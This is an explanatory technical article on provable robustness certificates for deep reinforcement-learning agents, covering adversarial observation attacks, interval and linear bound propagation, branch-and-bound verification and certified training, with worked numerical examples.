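# Provable robustness certificates for deep reinforcement-learning agents

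## How deep reinforcement-learning agents choose actions, and how altered observations mislead them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the agent's actions from its observations. Someone who alters an observation by an amount too small for a person to notice on a screen can often make the agent act badly. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no alteration up to a stated size will change the agent's action at a given observation (or, where actions are continuous, that none will change it by more than a stated amount). Researchers first developed such proofs, and ways of training networks that make the proofs easier to find, for image classifiers. From 2018 on, they extended these methods to agents.

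### States, rewards and policies

An agent acts in discrete time steps. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, which is just a number, and the environment moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the action, possibly with some chance involved. This set-up is a Markov decision process. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written $\pi$. The return is the total reward still to come, and most work discounts it by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

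$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step forever comes to $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

In a video game, the true state is stored in the console's memory, and the agent receives only the screen image. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore fed their network the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, a total of 28,224 numbers. Researchers in this field usually call that input "the state" too, which causes no problems unless someone tampers with the input so that it misrepresents the true state.

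### Deep Q-networks

The 2013 program was the first deep Q-network, or DQN. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best possible policy could play perfectly by always taking the highest-valued action, called the greedy action. A DQN approximates that function. It takes in an observation and outputs an estimated value for each action (the games that Mnih and colleagues tried had between 4 and 18 actions).

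Training relies on an identity, the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. So the network supplies part of its own training target, a device known as bootstrapping. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ the target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

and training shrinks the squared gap between $y$ and the current output $Q(s,a;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Suppose the reward is 1 and the best next action has an estimated value of 10. Then $y = 1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.9$, and if the current output is 10.4, training pushes it up. A target that shifts with every update makes learning unstable, so the weights $\theta^-$ belong to a lagging copy of the network, the target network, which stays frozen between periodic refreshes. The recorded steps come from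 a replay buffer, a large store of past experience from which the algorithm draws at random, because consecutive screens are too alike to learn from in order. During training the agent also takes a random action now and then, to explore.

A DQN's outputs are unreliable forecasts of the score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found that they were far too high in some Atari games, because taking the maximum of noisy estimates favours those that are too high. Their solution, Double DQN, uses the current network to pick the next action and the lagging copy to value it. Overestimation does not necessarily harm play, because the greedy choice depends only on which output is largest, and adding the same amount to every output does not change that.

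The dueling network of Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, builds this fact into the architecture. After some shared layers the network splits into two streams. One outputs a single number $V(s)$, the value of being in the state at all, and the other outputs an advantage $A(s,a)$ for each action, meaning how much better or worse that action is than the rest. A last step recombines them:

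$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \text{average of } A(s,\cdot)$$

The value and the average are the same for every action, so they cancel when two actions are compared, and the advantage stream alone determines which action the agent chooses. In the driving game Enduro, Wang and colleagues found that this stream responded strongly to the picture only when a car was immediately in front. On an empty road the choice of action hardly matters, so an attacker gains little by changing it, and a proof that it stays the same is of little use.

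### Policy networks

A policy network outputs the agent's behaviour directly instead of outputting values. If there are only a few possible actions, it can output a probability for each. If the action is a real number, such as the torque on a robot joint, it can output the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution from which the agent draws its action. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used a small network of this second kind, with two hidden layers of 64 units. Its training method, PPO, makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. PPO also limits each round of training by removing the incentive to change an action's probability further once it has moved more than, say, 20 percent from its old value in the favoured direction.

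*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy. A DQN cannot easily handle continuous actions, because finding the highest-valued one would mean solving an optimization problem at every step. Dividing the range into discrete settings quickly produces too many actions. An arm with seven joints and three settings per joint already has $3^7 = 2187$. DDPG instead trains two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates $Q(s,a)$ for a given action. The actor maps the observation to a single action, and training adjusts it in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

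When an observation is altered, a DQN chooses either the same action or a different one. The output of a DDPG actor, or the mean in PPO, nearly always shifts a little, so for these agents the useful question is how far it can shift.

### Small changes to the observation

Proving anything about small changes requires a definition of "small". The usual choice is the perturbation ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around an observation $s$, which contains all inputs in which no coordinate differs from that of $s$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Mathematicians call this an $\ell_\infty$ ball, although it is shaped like a box. For Atari screens with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon = 1/255$ allows every pixel to change by up to one step of brightness.

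A toy example shows how a tiny change to an observation can change an agent's action. The observation has two pixels, $x_1 = 0.50$ and $x_2 = 0.40$, and the value of "left" exceeds the value of "right" by $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.21$, which is 0.01, so the agent goes left. Darkening the first pixel by 1/255 and brightening the second by 1/255 lowers this difference by $5/255$, or about 0.020. The difference is now negative, so the agent goes right. Real inputs have far more pixels, and the effects of small changes add up. If the difference depended on 28,224 pixels with weights of only 0.01 each, changing every pixel by 1/255 in the harmful direction would lower it by about 1.1. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, traces this explanation to Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed in 2014 that networks are vulnerable largely because they behave almost linearly.

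An attacker finds the harmful direction from the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each pixel. For a network with weights $\theta$, the attacker picks a loss $L$ that grows as the originally chosen action loses its lead, and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises $L$. That is the fast gradient sign method. In the two-pixel example it finds the worst case exactly, because the function is linear. In a real network the gradient changes from place to place within the ball, so Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many smaller steps:

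$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, a)\right)$$

Here $a$ is the originally chosen action, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has changed too much back to the edge of the ball. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), with "descent" referring to the negative of the loss. It usually starts from a random point in the ball and is often repeated from several such points. It is still the standard test of robustness.

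In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a standard, undefended Double DQN to play Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Without an attack, it won every point, averaging 21 over 50 episodes. Under PGD with ten steps per frame and $\varepsilon = 1/255$, it averaged −21.

### The state-adversarial decision process

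In that experiment, the ball and the paddles stayed where they were, and only the picture changed. Zhang and colleagues formally modeled this situation as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set $B(s)$ of permitted observations for each state $s$, typically the perturbation ball, and an adversary $\nu$ that picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from that set. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, but the reward and the next state depend on its action and the true state $s$. Similarly, an error in a car's GPS reading changes where the car steers but not where the wall is.

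For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the worst adversary satisfies a modified Bellman equation:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\right]$$

The false observation $\hat s$ affects only the action the policy chooses, while the transition probabilities $p$ and the reward $R$ still depend on the true state $s$. Finding the worst adversary is an ordinary decision problem in which the adversary's actions are the observations it shows the agent, and its rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed. When there are only a few states, iteration can solve this problem exactly.

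Zhang and colleagues did so for an environment with three states, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, arranged in a circle. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the next one. It receives a reward of 1 for moving from $S_1$ or for staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and 0 otherwise. (The transition list in their appendix contains mistakes, so this description uses the rules that reproduce their values.) The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

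Without an adversary, the best policy is to leave $S_1$ and then stay put. It earns 1 at every step, so each state is worth 100. Suppose an adversary shows the agent $S_2$ whenever it is in $S_1$, and $S_1$ whenever it is in $S_2$ or $S_3$. The agent then stays in $S_1$ but leaves $S_2$ and $S_3$, so it never earns anything.

| Policy | Worst-case value of $S_1$ | Worst-case value of $S_2$ | Worst-case value of $S_3$ |
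|---|---|---|---|
| Leave $S_1$, stay in $S_2$ and $S_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Flip a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The coin-flipper keeps its 50 because it ignores the observation, so altering the observation cannot change how it acts. Any policy that ignores its observations is perfectly stable in this way, so a certificate that shows only stability does not show that the policy is good.

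The table also shows that when an adversary alters observations, an optimal stationary policy, meaning one that depends only on the current observation and does not change over time, need not exist. In an ordinary decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other in all states. Here, a policy worth 100 in $S_2$ and $S_3$ must always stay, whatever it observes, because the adversary would exploit any observation that sometimes made it move. But always staying is worth 0 in $S_1$, where flipping a coin is worth 50. The same paper gives a limit on the return an adversary can take away, in terms of how much the policy's action probabilities can change within $B(s)$.

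The policy in the three-state example is a lookup table, not a neural network, and it fails because the adversary can make any state look like any other. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish this intrinsic weakness of a policy from the fragility of the network that computes it. They think fragility is likely to be the main problem in Atari games. That seems right for Pong, because a one-step change in brightness does not make a ball on the left look like a ball on the right. Certified training addresses the network's fragility, but it cannot help where the permitted changes hide which state the agent is in.

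### Surviving attacks is not proof

PGD can fail to find an adversarial perturbation that exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which is decent evidence that gradient methods will not do much better. They also conceded that this "does not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima" with a much larger loss. Some defences have looked strong only because they made the gradient uninformative, a failure known as gradient masking. Durgule reports that many well-regarded image classifiers did markedly worse once researchers ran a stricter set of attacks.

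Evaluating agents leaves even more room for error. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, an ordinary PPO agent controlling a simulated two-legged walker earned an average episode reward of 4,620 when left alone. Random noise reduced this to 4,480. An attack guided by the value network from the agent's own training reduced it only to 4,589, and an attack that looked for the observation that changed the action most reduced it to 4,469. These results alone would have made the agent seem robust. But another attack, which first learned a new value function for the finished policy and then used that function's gradients, reduced the reward to 914. The value of $\varepsilon$ was the same throughout.

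The 2021 paper then used reinforcement learning to train the adversary, which lowered the rewards even of agents that the 2020 method had trained to resist attack. On two simulated walking tasks, earlier strong attacks had made ordinary agents stall and earn a small positive reward, but the learned adversary made them move in the wrong direction and earn a large negative one. Researchers may still find stronger attacks.

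It is also impossible to check every input in the ball one by one. Even if each of the 28,224 numbers in a DQN's input could only stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, a single observation would have up to $3^{28224}$ versions, a number with more than 13,000 digits. A proof has to cover all of them together, usually by computing sound bounds, which are upper and lower limits on the network's outputs that hold for every input in the ball.

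## Computing guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs

An algorithm bounds the network's outputs for every input in a perturbation ball at once by passing a description of the whole ball through the network, layer by layer. Most of the networks concerned alternate affine layers with activation functions. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums them and adds a constant (a convolutional layer is an affine layer whose weights repeat across the image). The activation function then acts on each neuron separately. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$.

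Either operation is easy to bound on its own. Bounding the whole network is harder because neurons depend on the same inputs and so cannot all take their extreme values together. An algorithm that tracked these dependencies exactly would soon have too many cases to handle, so practical methods discard some of the information. The resulting bounds are still valid, but wider than necessary.

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how much wider. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and three actions, whose Q-values are $A$, $B$ and $C$:

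$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

$$A = 2h_1 + h_2, \qquad B = h_1 + h_2, \qquad C = 3.5\,h_2$$

At the observation $(1, 0.5)$ the hidden values are 1.5 and 0.5, so the Q-values are 3.5, 2 and 1.75, and the agent takes action A. The aim is to find the certified radius, the largest $\varepsilon$ for which a method can prove that A keeps the highest Q-value throughout the ball. No correct method can certify a radius above 0.35, because at the input $(1.35, 0.15)$ the hidden values are 1.5 and 1.2, and A and C tie at 4.2.

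### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only two numbers for each neuron, a lower and an upper limit. For an affine layer it is convenient to write the interval as a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$. Each input is then $\mu_i + d_i$, where the deviation $d_i$ lies between $-r_i$ and $r_i$. A neuron with weights $w_i$ and constant $b$ has the value

$$\sum_i w_i \mu_i + b + \sum_i w_i d_i$$

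The last sum is largest when every deviation is at its limit and has the same sign as its weight, which makes it $\sum_i |w_i| r_i$. For a whole layer with weight matrix $W$, the new centre and radius are therefore

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with all minus signs removed. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so IBP applies it to the two ends of the interval. The same works for other increasing functions, such as tanh. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put the total cost at about two ordinary evaluations of the network.

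With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the example gives these intervals:

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| $h_1$ | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| $h_2$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| $A$ | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| $B$ | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| $C$ | 1.75 | 0.7 | 1.05 to 2.45 |

The lowest possible value of A, 2.9, is above the highest possible value of either other action, which proves that the agent takes action A throughout the ball. For other small values of $\varepsilon$, the radii of A and C are $6\varepsilon$ and $7\varepsilon$. Their centres are 1.75 apart, so the proof holds as long as $13\varepsilon < 1.75$, or up to $\varepsilon \approx 0.135$.

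That is well short of 0.35, partly because the table overstates how far A can move. Both hidden neurons are positive throughout this ball, so A is $2(x_1+x_2) + (x_1-x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$, which can move by only 0.4, not 0.6. Treating $h_1$ and $h_2$ as separate intervals ignores that both depend on the same $x_1$ and $x_2$. The final comparison loosens the bound further by setting the lowest A against the highest C, even though A is lowest when $h_2$ is small and C is highest when $h_2$ is large.

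### Bounding the difference between two outputs

The second loss is easy to avoid. The greedy action depends only on the differences between Q-values, so the algorithm can subtract one output's weights from the other's first and bound the result:

$$A - B = h_1, \qquad A - C = 2h_1 - 2.5\,h_2$$

Each hidden neuron can move by $2\varepsilon$, so $A - C$ is at least $1.75 - (2 + 2.5) \times 2\varepsilon = 1.75 - 9\varepsilon$, which stays positive up to $\varepsilon \approx 0.194$. The difference $A - B$ stays positive for much larger $\varepsilon$, so C sets the limit. The improvement from 0.135 to 0.194 takes almost no extra computation, and Gowal and colleagues used the same step in their version of IBP.

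Comparing the outputs' separate intervals can fail to show which output is larger, even when one always is. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) give an example with two outputs. The separate intervals show only that the first output minus the second is between −1 and 5.5. Bounding this difference directly shows that it is between 1 and 4, which proves that the first output is always larger.

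The step matters particularly for a dueling network, whose state value $V(s)$ cancels in the difference. If the algorithm bounds the outputs separately, any uncertainty about $V(s)$ lowers the winner's lower limit and raises every rival's upper limit. (With continuous actions, the limits on the output itself are what one wants.)

The first loss remains. The bound $1.75 - 9\varepsilon$ assumes that $h_1$ is at its lowest and $h_2$ is at its highest, but $h_1$ is lowest when $x_1$ is as small as possible, and $h_2$ is highest when $x_1$ is as large as possible.

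### Linear relaxation of ReLU

Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by describing each neuron with formulas in terms of earlier neurons and substituting numbers only at the end. Its two best-known versions were developed independently. Singh and colleagues created DeepPoly, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

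Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU is known to lie between $l$ and $u$. If $l \geq 0$, the ReLU passes $z$ through unchanged. If $u \leq 0$, it always outputs zero. In both cases the unit is stable, and a linear formula describes it exactly. If $l$ is negative and $u$ is positive, the unit is unstable. Its graph has a bend inside the range, and no single line fits it, so the method encloses it between two lines:

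$$\lambda z \;\leq\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\leq\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \leq \lambda \leq 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above that line between them. For the lower line, any slope $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 works, since $\lambda z$ is at most zero when $z$ is negative and at most $z$ when $z$ is positive.

The method then works backward from the output. To find a lower limit on $A - C$, it starts from $2h_1 - 2.5h_2$ and replaces each hidden neuron with its lower line if its coefficient is positive, or its upper line if its coefficient is negative, because a larger value of that neuron makes the difference smaller. In a deeper network, this step repeats until only the inputs are left. The result is a linear function $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + c$ that is never above the true difference. Its minimum over the ball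 is its value at the centre minus $\varepsilon(|a_1| + |a_2|)$.

Up to $\varepsilon = 0.25$ both hidden units in the example are stable, so the substitution is exact:

$$A - C = 2(x_1 + x_2) - 2.5(x_1 - x_2) = -0.5x_1 + 4.5x_2$$

The two opposing contributions of $x_1$ mostly cancel, so the minimum over the ball is $1.75 - 5\varepsilon$, compared with $1.75 - 9\varepsilon$ from interval bounds.

At $\varepsilon = 0.35$ the second unit is unstable. Its input $x_1 - x_2$ runs from $-0.2$ to $1.2$, so the upper line has slope $1.2/1.4 = 6/7$, and $h_2 \leq \tfrac{6}{7}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.2)$. The first unit's input runs from 0.8 to 2.2, so $h_1$ is still exactly $x_1 + x_2$. Substituting both gives

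$$A - C \;\geq\; 2(x_1 + x_2) - 2.5 \times \tfrac{6}{7}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.2) = \tfrac{1}{7}\left(-x_1 + 29x_2 - 3\right)$$

The lowest value is at $x_1 = 1.35$ and $x_2 = 0.15$, where the bracket is $-1.35 + 4.35 - 3 = 0$. The lower bound is positive for $\varepsilon$ below $0.35$, so the method certifies A all the way to the true limit. The bound is tight here even though one unit is unstable, because $x_1 - x_2$ is at the top of its range at the worst input, where the upper line touches the ReLU.

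This is partly luck. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $x_1 - x_2$ runs from $-0.5$ to $1.5$, the slope is $0.75$, and $h_2 \leq 0.75(x_1 - x_2) + 0.375$. Then

$$A - C \;\geq\; 0.125x_1 + 3.875x_2 - 0.9375$$

The coefficient of $x_1$ is now positive, so the minimum moves to a different corner, $(0.5, 0)$, where it is $-0.875$. The true value of $A - C$ at that corner is $-0.25$. The upper line gives $h_2 = 0.75$ there instead of the true 0.5, and the factor of 2.5 turns that error of 0.25 into 0.625. The true minimum over the ball is $-0.75$, at $(1.5, 0)$. Interval bounds on the difference give $-2.75$, and comparing separate intervals gives $-4.25$.

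Linear relaxation also needs the subtraction step. If the algorithm finds linear bounds for A and C separately and then compares the resulting numbers, the bounds allow A to fall by $4\varepsilon$ and C to rise by $7\varepsilon$, so the proof works only for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.159. Interval bounds on the difference prove robustness for larger $\varepsilon$.

| Certified radius in the example | Outputs bounded separately | Difference bounded directly |
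|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.135 | 0.194 |
| Linear bounds | 0.159 | 0.35 |

A larger network has no simple formula for the certified radius, because $l$, $u$ and the slopes all change with $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues find the radius by binary search, raising $\varepsilon$ after each successful proof and lowering it after each failure. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions, such as tanh. Where the curve bends downward, for instance, the lower bound is a line joining two points on the curve, and the upper bound is a tangent.

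### Choosing the lower line

Bounding $A - C$ did not require the lower line of an unstable unit. Other bounds do, and they depend on the line's slope $\lambda$. CROWN and DeepPoly both choose the slope that minimizes the area between the two lines, which is 1 if $u$ is larger than $|l|$ and 0 if it is smaller. Zhang and colleagues compared this adaptive rule with Fast-Lin, an earlier method whose lower line is always parallel to the upper one. On their larger ReLU networks, the adaptive rule increased the certified radius by 19 to 26 percent.

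Both lower lines are valid, but DeepPoly keeps only one. Singh and colleagues explain that if it kept both, a neuron that adds up $p$ unstable units would have $2^p$ lower bounds, and the number would keep multiplying in later layers.

Minimizing the area does not always give the tightest bound. In the example at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the smallest-area rule picks slope 1 for $h_2$. This gives $B = h_1 + h_2 \geq (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1 \geq 1$, which is the true minimum of $B$, while slope 0 gives a lower bound of only 0.5. But for $h_2$ alone, slope 1 gives a lower bound of $-0.5$, while plain intervals give the correct minimum of 0, since a ReLU is never negative.

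Linear bounds can be looser than interval bounds, sometimes by a wide margin. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested a small handwritten-digit classifier that they had trained with IBP. At a perturbation radius of 0.3, IBP failed to certify the correct answer for 10.68 percent of the test images, while CROWN failed for 65.26 percent. Training a network against one kind of bound can make it suited only to that kind. However, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* that linear bounds are provably at least as tight as interval bounds if every unstable unit gets slope 0. A later refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the search can stop at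 any time.

### What tighter bounds cost

The upper line of an unstable unit depends on $l$ and $u$, so the algorithm needs limits on every hidden neuron before it can bound the outputs. Interval arithmetic gives these limits exactly in the first hidden layer, but not in deeper layers. For one neuron in Singh and colleagues' example, it gives limits of 0 and 4, while backward substitution gives 0 and 3. A wider range puts the upper line further from the ReLU and can make a stable unit look unstable.

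CROWN and DeepPoly therefore run a separate backward substitution for each hidden neuron, treating it as an output. For a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, this takes on the order of $m^2n^3$ operations, compared with $mn^2$ for an ordinary evaluation, an increase by a factor of $mn$, the number of neurons. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues could certify one input to a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. That is fast enough to check a finished network on a hundred images, but far too slow for training, which has to recompute the bounds after every update.

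The 2019 paper introduced a compromise called CROWN-IBP, which first runs IBP through the network to get rough limits on the hidden neurons, then does a single backward substitution from the outputs. This takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary evaluation multiplied by the number of outputs. In Xu and colleagues' example of a small network with two hidden layers, IBP places the output between −56 and 32. Backward substitution, using the same interval limits for the hidden neurons and slope 0 for the lower lines, narrows this to between −42 and about 24.3.

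Linear relaxation can also run forward, expressing every neuron as a linear function of the inputs, layer by layer. The computation required then grows with the number of inputs instead of the number of outputs. An Atari agent's network has 28,224 inputs and at most 18 outputs, so the backward version is the clear choice.

| Method | Source of hidden-neuron limits | Approximate cost, in ordinary evaluations |
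|---|---|---|
| IBP | Intervals | 2 |
| IBP plus backward substitution | Intervals | Number of outputs |
| Forward linear bounds | Linear functions of the inputs | Number of inputs |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | Backward substitution from each neuron | Number of neurons |

Researchers originally had to derive and program these calculations separately for each type of network. Xu and colleagues automated the work with the auto_LiRPA library (LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis). It takes a model written in PyTorch, a standard neural-network framework, and treats it as a graph of elementary operations. The library has a rule for passing linear bounds backward through each type of operation, and it adds their coefficients where paths meet. Networks that split and rejoin, such as dueling networks, therefore need no special treatment. The user can choose any of the combinations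 in the table. The bounds are also differentiable, meaning that the library can calculate how they would change with each weight, so they can be used in training. Most research on certified reinforcement-learning agents uses this library.

Tighter bounds alone do not produce useful certificates for ordinary networks. In the 2018 experiments, CROWN certified an average radius of only 0.00169 for a seven-layer image classifier with standard training, which is less than half of one step of pixel brightness. Each certificate covered a single randomly chosen wrong class, and a radius that covered every wrong class could be no larger. Certified training tries to reduce both the network's real fragility and the slack in the bounds, though this figure does not separate their effects.

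### Exact verification and branch-and-bound

An exact method would find the true minimum of $A - C$. Each unstable unit can be on or off, and once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to minimise. But $k$ unstable units have up to $2^k$ combinations of states, which is more than a billion for 30 units. The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in every case. Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network with only 300 neurons.

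Exact methods remain useful because they can settle cases that attacks and loose bounds leave open. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight that a small network classified correctly under the worst change that projected gradient descent could find in 200 steps with 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a two. To evaluate their trained classifiers, they gave an exact solver ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that failed too, they counted the image as vulnerable.

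Branch-and-bound is the usual way to avoid looking at every combination. The verifier first computes cheap bounds for the whole ball. If they do not settle the question, it picks an unstable unit, splits the problem into a case where the unit is on and a case where it is off, and bounds each separately. It drops any case that it can prove and splits the others again. In the example at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, one split is enough:

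- If $x_1 \geq x_2$, then $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and $A - C = -0.5x_1 + 4.5x_2$, which is at least $-0.75$.
- If $x_1 \leq x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$, and $A - C = 2(x_1 + x_2)$, which is at least 1 over the whole ball, and at least 2 if the algorithm also uses the condition $x_1 \leq x_2$.

The smaller of the two limits is $-0.75$, the exact minimum. A single split therefore proves that C never leads A by more than 0.8 in this ball, which the linear bound of $-0.875$ is too loose to prove.

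The leading verifier of this kind, α,β-CROWN, uses auto_LiRPA to compute its bounds. The α refers to the adjustable slopes, and the β to a method for including conditions such as $x_1 \leq x_2$ in the backward substitution. In the example, this method raises the second limit above 1. α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). That year its developers had added a procedure that discards parts of the input region where no violation is possible and tightens the hidden-neuron limits in the rest. In one application to control systems, this more than halved both the problem size and the running time. NeuralSAT, which came second, borrows a technique from logic solvers in which each dead end adds a rule that prevents the search from repeating the mistake.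 PyRAT came third and splits either the input ranges or the ReLUs, depending on the problem.

Under the competition rules, a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer, such as a false proof, loses 150. Rounding can cause false proofs. The derivations above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a slightly positive bound may be positive only because of rounding error. DeepPoly and PyRAT account for rounding error. Singh and colleagues note that Reluplex and Fast-Lin did not.

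The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its size than on how many unstable units the perturbation creates and how narrowly the property holds or fails. The 2025 test networks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it concerned changes to a single pixel. Another set of problems used image classifiers with about 70,000 parameters and allowed 100 seconds per image at $\varepsilon = 1/255$. Its designers kept only images that neither a strong attack nor plain linear bounds could resolve.

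For a reinforcement-learning agent, one such answer covers one observation. If each step needed the full 100 seconds, certifying 1,000 steps of play would take about 28 hours. Researchers have therefore mostly used IBP, or IBP plus backward substitution, and trained their agents' networks so that these faster-to-compute bounds are tight enough.

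## Certified training in image classification

Like a deep Q-network, an image classifier outputs one number for each option. Its options are classes of object, the numbers are called logits, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. Each training image is labelled with its correct class. Most of the research uses two collections of images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing). Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that it gives the right answer throughout the perturbation ball.

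Networks that are not trained for certification have certified accuracy close to zero, even when they resist attacks well. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images altered by projected gradient descent, a method called adversarial training. At $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the classifier withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on 72.41 percent of the test images. The verifier α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove any of the first ten robust. Ten images is a small sample, but all five adversarially trained networks in the paper gave the same result. Most of the images were probably robust, but the bounds were too loose to prove it.

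### From bounds to a training loss

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) introduced DiffAI, a method and software package for making the bounds part of training. Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once, using a simplified description of the set. For a neural network, this means passing the perturbation ball through the layers. The calculation is differentiable, so training can adjust the weights to improve the resulting bounds.

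If $Z(x,\varepsilon)$ is the region of possible outputs that the calculation gives for the ball around image $x$, and $\ell(z,y)$ is the ordinary loss for logits $z$ and correct label $y$, the DiffAI loss is

$$L_{\text{DiffAI}} = \max_{z \in Z(x,\varepsilon)} \ell(z, y)$$

The region contains every output the network can produce for inputs in the ball, so no attack of that size can cause a higher loss. Earlier attempts at provable training had handled networks with at most two convolutional layers. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) extended DiffAI to ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers. Researchers at ETH Zurich also applied DiffAI to a game-playing agent.

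Gowal and colleagues used plain intervals and the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers:

$$\ell(z,y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{\,z_i - z_y}\Big)$$

This loss rises when a wrong logit rises and when the correct one falls. Over a box of possible logits, it is therefore highest when the correct logit is at its lower limit and every other logit is at its upper limit. These are the worst-case logits, $\hat z(\varepsilon)$. The full training loss mixes the losses on the ordinary and the worst-case logits:

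$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\varepsilon), y)$$

The robust weight, $1-\kappa$, sets how much the bounds count.

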